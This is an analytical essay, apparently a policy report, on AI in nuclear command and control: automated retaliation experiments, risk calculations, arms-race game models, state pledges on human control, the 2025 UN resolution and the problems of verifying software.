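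Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin controlled the launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack. Both said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

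The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| Study | Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | Support for attacking despite the threat | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | 800 members of the UK public | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the UK public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
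| 3 (October 2024) | 117 UK Members of Parliament | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat that left the decision to Putin. The description of the automated threat stressed that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study dropped that sentence and its counterpart about Putin. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. The effect on willingness to defy, which matters most to a state making a threat, therefore seems to depend partly on how starkly the machine's role is described.

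It is also unclear why participants in the first study backed away from the automated threat. To deter an opponent, a threat has to make defiance more dangerous than compliance. Automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked, but it also raised the expected chance of an accident by about 13 points if NATO did not. On those averages, attacking added no more danger under automation than without it. Participants may have backed away because the whole situation frightened them, or because they hoped Russia would switch the system off if NATO held back.

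The nine-point shift among the MPs amounts to about ten people. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, or thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article about the experiments.

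The threat also worked against Russia's interests. In the first study, participants began by reading a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, both explicit threats made participants see Russia as more dangerous. They also made participants more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. The automated threat did not affect these views significantly more than the explicit threat under human control, perhaps because hostility to Russia was already so high.

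### What survey answers show about leaders

Public opinion can limit what leaders do in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also cite a review of 162 paired experiments on ordinary people and elites, in which over 98% of the effects pointed the same way in both groups. Nuclear weapons may be an exception, because other studies have found large gaps between elite and public support for nuclear use. In these experiments, too, the MPs differed from the public on credibility and accidents.

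Most MPs would not make the decision themselves. A prime minister would have intelligence, military advice and allies to consult, and would know that a mistake could kill millions of people. The participants were also told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to judge whether it did. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is unlikely to share its software as proof, and could bluff to gain the advantage without the risk.

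The experiments also provide little evidence about retaliation. The machine in the scenario would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack, to protect an invasion, whereas Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions. The results are a reason to worry that an aggressor might see some use in automation, but they don't show that a Dead Hand would deter a nuclear attack, or that a leader who had one would wait longer before launching.

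### A break-even calculation

Automatic retaliation reduces the total risk only if it prevents more wars than it causes. If a and b are the yearly chances of a nuclear attack without and with automation, and f is the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake, the condition is:

f < a − b

Suppose automation cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Assuming a false launch would do as much harm as an attack, automation reduces the total risk only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a false launch.

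| Yearly chance of attack | Yearly chance of false launch | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no automation) | None added | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,670 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 |

The assumption of equal harm probably favours automation. Without automation, a strike on the leadership might sometimes prevent retaliation and leave one country destroyed instead of two. If guaranteed retaliation made the average attack 50% more harmful, and a false launch did as much harm as such an attack, the limit would fall to about 1 in 6,000.

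Automation could also prevent some wars if leaders who trusted the system launched less often on false warnings. The case for it would be stronger if it were switched on only in a crisis. If the chance of an attack during a two-week crisis was 1 in 100 and automation halved it, the system would break even with a 1 in 200 chance of a false launch in those two weeks. But sensors and communication lines are also most likely to come under attack during a crisis.

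Nobody can measure the benefit of automatic retaliation well. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The probability of such a record would be about 93% if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, and about 96% if it were 1 in 2,000. We therefore can't tell from this record which rate is closer to the truth, let alone whether a particular system caused the difference.

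The chance of a false launch is just as hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 2,000 a year, engineers would have to run the system for about 6,000 years without a false launch. They could instead estimate each step separately. Suppose leaders activate the system once in ten years, and each activation carries a 1 in 100 chance of a false report of explosions and a 1 in 100 chance of losing contact with the leadership. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of a false launch is 1 in 100,000, far below 1 in 2,000.

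But a single event could both set off the sensors and cut the lines to the leadership. A nuclear explosion in the capital, whether from an accident or a terrorist bomb, would do this. If the chance of such an event was 1 in 500 per activation, the yearly risk would be 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times as high and uses up 40% of the allowance. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. An automatic system would withhold retaliation only if its designers had planned for this case.

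Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though this target is known only from an interview. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so a system that met the target would easily pass the test. But the target did not cover false alarms, and the designers could not have tested whether they had met it.

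### Officers instead of machines

The older alternative to automatic retaliation is to delegate launch authority to officers in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz say American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, is closer to delegation than to automation.

Delegation creates its own risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch, which grows with the number of people who can act alone. If seven commanders each had a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, their combined risk would equal the entire allowance of 1 in 2,000. Requiring two officers to agree would reduce this risk but make it more likely that an attack left nobody able to give the order.

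A machine won't panic or disobey, and it will carry out a threat that an officer might refuse to carry out. That reliability helps deter an attack, but it is very dangerous if a warning is false, because the machine would retaliate anyway. An officer can notice that only one bomb has exploded, try another telephone line, or wait, though an officer who has only the machine's report may well follow it.

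Officers are most useful where they have time. If the enemy can't find a submarine, its commander can spend hours or days establishing whether the government still exists. An officer with authority over silo missiles that are about to be destroyed has the same few minutes as the president, and probably less information.

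## Why do states adopt faster systems that may leave all of them less safe?

Governments have known about most of the dangers of fast forces since the Cold War, but the main nuclear powers are still making theirs faster. One explanation is that each would rather live with the dangers than be the only one with slow forces. Another is that they would buy the technology whatever their rivals did. An agreement with a rival can address only the first motive, so the second needs a different remedy.

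### Defence that looks like a threat

The first explanation is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that it could only be meant for attack, since the British navy could never reach Berlin. He overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the British navy could seize at any time.

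Jervis argues that the security dilemma is weaker when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces by spending less than a dollar on defence, each round of spending is smaller than the last, and the build-up eventually stops. If attack has the advantage and wars are likely to be short, a state can't wait for clear proof that its rival is arming.

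Military AI makes it hard to tell defence from offence, since the same software can often serve both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could easily disagree about which is ahead.

### An adoption game

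In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, he wrote, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore leaned towards building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never listed the option of neither side building.

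A simple game restores that option. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a faster military system. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both adopt. If only one adopts, the state that holds back gets 0. The adopter's result depends on how much it could do with its lead, and in the first version it is 4. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
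| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Adopting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the second version, B's second strike is secure, so A gains little from a lead. Adopting alone still costs money and adds the risk of accidents, so it is now worth only 2.

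| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A adopts | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither state now wants to adopt if the other holds back, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual adoption can also last, because a state that expects its rival to adopt gets 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Jervis calls this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

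Submarines that an enemy can't find therefore discourage states from launching a first strike in a crisis and from building, in peacetime, the systems that such a strike would need. But the second game fits nuclear forces better than conventional ones. A state that expects a short war over territory may gain a great deal from being faster, however secure its rival's submarines are.

### Verification and beliefs about the rival

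In the second game, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let q be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3q to A on average, while adopting is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when:

3q > 1 + q, so q > 1/2

Two states that would both be content with restraint can therefore both adopt faster systems if each thinks the other is probably playing the first game, in which it would adopt them whatever its rival did.

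Verification makes trust less risky. Suppose inspectors or satellites would reveal B's adoption early enough for A to catch up, so that holding back while B adopts is worth 0.8 to A instead of 0. A then does better by holding back whenever q is above 1/6, so it no longer has to believe that B is likely to keep its word.

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even in the first game if the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state holds back until it detects the other adopting, then adopts permanently, and each values next year's result at 80% of this year's. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards, instead of a steady 3. With these numbers, cheating leaves it worse off if discovery takes four years, but slightly better off if it takes five.

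Missile silos take years to build and satellites can see them, so a state would probably discover in time if a rival cheated by building them. A change to targeting software could stay hidden for much longer.

A state might instead try to convince its rival that its intentions are peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can do this without endangering itself only when others can tell offence from defence and neither has a clear advantage. If defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive forces whatever its motives, so only a large concession would prove peaceful intentions. If nobody can tell offence from defence, as with much military software, his argument implies that a state would endanger itself by reassuring its rival.

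### The reasons governments give

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made the plainest official case for speed in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (US Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend, but he gave no estimate of either risk.

He ordered seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for tasks that range from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes and another to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. At that pace, a system inspected in March might be different by May.

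The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it refers to classified annexes. It names no rival state. Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", but said the race was fuelled by the pace of innovation in America's private sector. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes the aim as extending a lead the United States already has.

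The best recent guide to China is Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Official Chinese documents disclose little about AI in nuclear forces. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires and never to use nuclear weapons first. It also calls for better early warning, command and control, "missile penetration, and rapid response".

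Chinese academics are more open about their fears. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern about their ability to retaliate. They argued that AI could do harm without finding every launcher, by making retaliation less credible. They predicted an arms race that could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. They also suggested that a defender could hide its forces better, attack the enemy's sensors or fool the enemy's software, but acknowledged that these measures could deepen the security dilemma.

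Their report also raised the hopeful possibility that, where governments don't trust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing.

Saalman found signs of AI work on recognising targets, combining radar data and predicting the paths of hypersonic gliders. But for several of China's nuclear-capable systems, her evidence suggests only that AI would be useful or may be present, not that it is in service.

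Russian leaders speak more about American missile defence than about American AI. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo as answers to missile defence and to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited it. In November 2025 he spoke about AI mainly as a matter of sovereignty, saying that Russia needed its own language models because it could not depend on foreign ones. There is little public evidence of what AI, if any, Russia has put into its nuclear forces.

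### Golden Dome and the end of New START

American missile defence used to be designed to stop small attacks, such as one from North Korea, and the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against any foreign missile attack. The plans include interceptors in space and ways to stop missiles before launch. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called the project deeply destabilising.

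Both sides have a case. A shield that protected American command posts and silos would give a president less reason to launch early, and Trump's order also promised to guarantee the country's second strike. But a shield also works best against the few missiles that would survive a first strike. Suppose a state wants 100 warheads to reach their targets after it has been attacked. If a share s of its force survives to be launched and the defence stops a share d of those warheads, it needs:

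warheads = 100 / (s × (1 − d))

| Share that survives to be launched | Share the defence stops | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 500 |
| 20% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 2,500 |
| 90%, by launching on warning | 80% | About 560 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Golden Dome could stop 80% of a large attack. But a state facing a defence that good could either build five times as many warheads or keep roughly its current force and launch before the attack lands. It could also add decoys, which would lower d. Because missiles take years to build and stay in service for decades, planners have to guess how good the shield might become, and they may well guess high.

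China's white paper lists both missile penetration and rapid response, which fits this logic. But Golden Dome can't have started China's build-up, because satellite images had revealed hundreds of new Chinese missile silos by 2021. Earlier American defences may have played a part.

Meanwhile, the United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their strategic nuclear weapons. The last one, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of the verification had ended before the treaty expired in February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. He said Russia would watch American missile defence plans closely, including any preparations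 to put interceptors in space.

Kimball (2026), an arms control campaigner, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control after the expiry but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China since. Kimball also reports that all three countries are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

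Losing information about each other's forces can push both sides to build more warheads, even if neither wants more. Suppose each side has 1,500 but knows only that the other has between 1,500 and 2,500. If cautious planners on both sides prepare for the higher figure, both forces will grow, and each side will see the other's growth as confirmation that it was right to be cautious.

### Is it an arms race?

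Others besides Hegseth use the term. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to conventional forces and nuclear command, and Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) use the phrase "tripolar arms race" in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The description is useful only if one state's adoption causes another's, since the three may otherwise just be buying the same new technology at the same time.

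In the early twentieth century the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised a model that separates these causes. In its simplest form, a state's forces change each year by:

change = a × rival's forces − b × own forces + g

Here a measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, and b measures how much the cost of its own forces holds it back. The term g covers everything else that drives it to arm, such as new technology or pressure from industry.

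If two identical states have b at 0.5 and g at 10, and neither reacts to the other (a = 0), their forces settle at 20 each. If a is 0.3, they settle at 50 each. If a new technology doubles g for both states, their forces double in either case, to 40 or 100. Parallel growth therefore can't show whether the states are reacting to each other. To show that, one side would have to change alone, for example by cancelling a programme, and the other would have to change afterwards.

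Rivalry is more likely to be the cause if a state adopts a system after learning of its rival's, and if the new system counters or matches that one. It is also more likely if states without that rival adopt fewer such systems. Records should show that officials discussed the rival before they made the decision, because a leader who wants money for a programme has every reason to mention a rival afterwards.

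Russia's nuclear-powered missile and torpedo meet these tests fairly well. They came after the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty, they were designed to evade interceptors, and Putin gave missile defence as the reason for them. He could also have had other motives, such as prestige.

The evidence on AI is much weaker. Hegseth's 30-day rule ties American updates to the release dates of commercial models, regardless of what China's forces have done. One of his seven projects will give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom do office work that any large organisation might want to automate. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, justified rapid adoption by saying that the department had used too little AI, and that he mentioned efficiency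 as well as fighting. Hegseth also hoped that the team leading the work would attract more technology workers, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

India is outside the contest between the United States and China but is adopting many of the same tools. Saalman found that its official documents mostly present military AI as a way to deal with border incursions, terrorism, smuggling and natural disasters. India is only a rough comparison, because it has nuclear-armed rivals of its own.

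Careless citation can make the race look more certain than it is. Nazir and Imtiaz cite Saalman's survey as evidence of Chinese work on AI for managing warships and evaluating threat patterns, but the survey lists both under India.

The evidence of rivalry is stronger in the contest between finding nuclear forces and hiding them. Saalman notes that Chinese technical papers draw heavily on American research, whether to copy it or to counter it, and Chen and Zhu were clearly writing about American tracking. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors could threaten US missile submarines, and suggested exploring mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. According to recent technical studies, that threat is unlikely to emerge for decades. If the United States built the missiles anyway, it would be enlarging its nuclear force out of fear of AI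 before AI could threaten the submarines.

But these are academic papers and a laboratory report, and they don't show what persuaded decision-makers. On present evidence, commercial technology and domestic interests probably explain most of the adoption of planning and office software, while rivalry explains more of the work on tracking, hiding and missile defence.

Describing the competition between states as a race can also help start one. Rendall and colleagues, who write about the competition to build AI more capable than people, think China does not yet appear determined to race for it, and they warn the United States against provoking such a race. In the second adoption game, a state that puts q at 60% holds back. If speeches about winning the race lower its estimate to 40%, it adopts, even though its rival has done nothing.

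### The danger of falling behind

A serious argument supports Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk. A state that falls behind may tempt its rival to attack, or may itself start a war out of fear of its own decline. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. On this view, if one side has already adopted faster systems, the other makes war less likely by catching up.

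American officials had a similar dispute around 1950 over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. Opponents replied that the United States was strong enough to be safe even if it fell behind for a while. The United States tested one in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, so nobody found out what an American delay would have meant.

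Jervis's analysis supports the opponents' general point. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised doesn't have to match its rival's every move, because it has time to see what the rival does and respond. Nuclear forces can survive a surprise if they have submarines, protected command posts and reliable communications, and a state can have all of these even if its rival has faster software. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against AI far more capable than people. If he is right, a state can tolerate being worse than its rival at hunting missiles, but it would be in danger if it fell behind in protecting its own.

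The reply is less convincing for conventional forces. A country whose air defences are too slow to stop a drone attack can't make up for it with a submarine, and it may lose territory before it has time to adapt, so it has good reason to match a faster rival. But this justifies faster defences, not faster strikes deep inside the rival's territory. In his memorandum, Hegseth demands speed from the whole department without distinguishing between the two.

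## What limits on AI in nuclear forces have states accepted?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, or have endorsed the idea. Most of their statements concern the decision to launch. Few governments have made the same promise about the warnings and advice that inform that decision, where they are most likely to use AI. None of the promises is part of a treaty, and no state can reliably check whether another is keeping its promises.

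### Comparing the promises

The United States, Britain and France made the widest promise in a paper submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The three governments promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of national statements last reviewed in July 2026. Informing a decision means giving the leader warnings, analysis and options, and executing it means sending the order and carrying it out.

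In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed a much narrower principle, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The table compares the main statements, based on a plain reading of the words the Arms Control Association quoted.

| Statement | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Information behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
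| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Implied | Yes | Not in the clause on human action |
| Pakistan's submission to the United Nations | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Implied | Implied | Not mentioned |
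| India's foreign secretary, February 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Implied | Unclear | Unclear |

Section 1638 is the only measure here that a legislature passed. In it, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. A missile crew turning its keys would satisfy that clause, regardless of what information software had given the president beforehand.

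The Trump administration repeated the 2022 promise in May 2026 but left out a phrase. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review had required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the new version omits the quoted words. They may have been cut only for brevity, but a lawyer could argue that a person at any one step satisfies the new wording, whereas the old wording called for a person at every critical step.

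Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation). This could mean that humans are involved at every stage from radar to launch, or that software may do everything except one decisive step. The statement is compatible with Perimeter as Pavel Podvig describes it, in which officers in a bunker make the final decision.

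In its white paper, China wants "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. But even a force that took no unauthorised actions could act on a false warning.

Pakistan went further than its own submission by endorsing the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI and repeats the 2022 wording on informing and executing. On paper, Pakistan has committed to more than China or India has. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

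### What a promise about information would require

Ordinary warning software shows the difference between the narrow and wide promises. Suppose a program receives 10,000 radar tracks an hour, discards 9,990 as debris or noise, and shows officers the remaining ten. The officers check all ten, and the president makes every decision. The government has kept the narrow promise, which covers only the launch decision, even if the program discarded a real missile or passed on ten tracks of debris that looked like an attack.

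Under the 2022 wording, discarding a track is arguably an action critical to informing the president, so a person should be involved. If a person had to look at each track for ten seconds, the job would take about 28 officers working without a break, and the program would save them almost no work. If it is enough that an engineer approved the filter's settings last year, every existing system probably complies already.

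The governments have not said which of these they mean. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

The broad pledge clearly does not ban AI in nuclear command. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate it as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI should be used throughout the system, where it can help with warning and detection, while the president keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons.

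Strategic Command seems to read the promise in a similar way. Its commander, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He was describing the analysis of large streams of data, which is the kind of work that informs a decision. Two months later the administration renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop for informing the president. The two statements are consistent only if "in the loop" allows software to do much of the analysis.

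Shanahan welcomes the consensus on launch decisions but thinks it overshadows a harder problem, that AI in and around nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The experiments on automation bias and the history of false alarms support this concern. A president who ordered a launch because of a faulty display would still meet the standard of human control that Biden and Xi affirmed.

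### A promise that costs little

McGuire remembers suggesting in mid-2021, while at the White House, that the United States should say it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found this odd and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had more pressing things to argue about.

His story suggests why states have made the narrow promise so readily. Leaders don't want to hand their most important power to a machine, so they give up very little by promising to keep it. Warning and analysis are different, because armed forces want to use AI there.

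The narrow promise still has some value. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, and two American specialists proposed a more ambitious system in 2019. To revive either idea, a government would now have to break a public promise. The American promise has also outlasted the Democratic administration that made it, since Congress endorsed a version of it and a Republican administration renewed it.

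Getting China to join took about two years. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior official for arms control on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the result an agreement. Each government published the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, which he counts as a success by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China. Washington can infer from the sentence that Beijing was willing to be quoted, but cannot infer anything about the software in Chinese command posts.

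Multilateral texts have not consistently included the broad wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions. It was in a draft of the political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023, but Kimball points out that the published version does not contain it. The wording reappeared a year later in the Blueprint for Action.

### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, title shortened), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states eliminate those weapons. This goes further than any of the national promises because it applies to the systems as a whole. The Assembly also urged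 nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to inform other governments about them voluntarily.

The Assembly can't enforce such a demand. Mexico, which introduced the text, stressed that it created no new mechanism and cost nothing.

The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of them have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

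Russia gave its reasons the day before the committee vote, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear forces from the rest of strategic stability, and that the discussion belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the text premature because governments share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control. He argued that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

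The objection about definitions is fair, as the radar example shows. But the Assembly had called for work on "common understandings", which is how governments would arrive at definitions. Russia itself used undefined terms a few months later, when it told the NPT conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role". Its claim that nuclear-armed states should talk first among themselves is weaker because they are not doing so.

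The votes of the three Western powers are harder to explain, because the Assembly had taken note of their existing promises. France spoke for all three after the committee vote, and its *Explanation of vote* (2025) starts from their shared goal of a world without nuclear weapons and from the NPT as the foundation for reaching it. The resolution's wording suggests several points they might have disagreed with. It ties human control to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, covers whole command systems, and asks governments to publish how they keep control.

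In the full Assembly, seven states voted against a paragraph on the technical limits of AI, which mentions malfunctions, intrusion and hallucinations. A paragraph putting the subject on the provisional agenda for 2026 passed by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The eight votes against are hard to explain by careless drafting, because the paragraph only scheduled another discussion.

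*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation, speaking about a resolution on military AI in general, warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same fear may have shaped the US vote on the separate resolution on nuclear command, but it can't explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the general resolution.

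Some supporters also had reservations. Australia voted for the text as a signal that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear policy, but wanted more on how AI could reduce nuclear risks.

### Other forums

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which have renounced such weapons, held their first review conference in late 2026. In their final declaration, they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned that AI in early warning and command could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

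The conference may have had some influence on states that stayed away. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. But both concern the victims of past tests and don't limit how Britain or France can use its weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states attend NPT meetings, but the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The summits on responsible military AI, most recently in A Coruña, Spain, lack American, Russian and Chinese support, and Kimball thinks their agenda is too broad to deal properly with nuclear weapons. He also found the General Assembly's informal exchanges on military AI inconclusive.

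### Limits set by suppliers

AI companies can write their own limits into contracts, which matters more now that armed forces buy the same models as everyone else. Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly helped rank targets in Iran, had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, and one reported exchange concerned an incoming missile.

Officers can't ask an AI supplier for permission during an incoming missile's 30-minute flight, so the contract has to settle beforehand whether they may use the model for missile warning and interception. A ban on every nuclear use might also remove software that helps officers recognise a false alarm. A ban on choosing nuclear targets or sending launch orders would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't restrict the use of AI in most of the work that informs a president.

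Suppliers have limited power over how governments use their AI. A government can buy from a competitor or run a model released for anyone to use. On a classified network, the supplier may not be able to see what its customer is doing. A contract that rules out nuclear use also can't easily cover ordinary office software whose output later reaches nuclear planners.

It is also reasonable to object to letting companies decide, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a contract, and a military that depends on software needs to know that its owner won't withdraw it in a crisis. Kimball distrusts the companies because their leaders profit from military demand for AI. He thinks they have a moral duty to help but can't be counted on, and wants legislation and international agreements instead.

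### Why verification is so difficult

States can use satellites to count missile silos, and under New START American and Russian inspectors could also visit bases and count warheads. Inspectors checking a promise about software would have little to count, because the only difference between a system that waits for a person and one that doesn't may be a single setting.

If a government let foreign inspectors examine a program and they found nothing wrong, they could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anybody altered it. A matching fingerprint a year later would show that the file was the one they had approved, but not that the computers in an actual command post were running it, or that no other computer had a different version. Technicians could also install an update after the inspectors left.

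Random inspections would help only slowly. If one command system in 100 contained a forbidden function and inspectors examined ten at random each year, they would have a 10% chance of reaching it in a given year. Their chance over four years would be:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

In the repeated adoption game, which used invented payoffs, cheating was worthwhile unless the rival discovered it within four years, so a 34% chance of detection would be poor protection. Even that figure assumes that inspectors would recognise the function when they saw it and that the state would not switch it off before they arrived.

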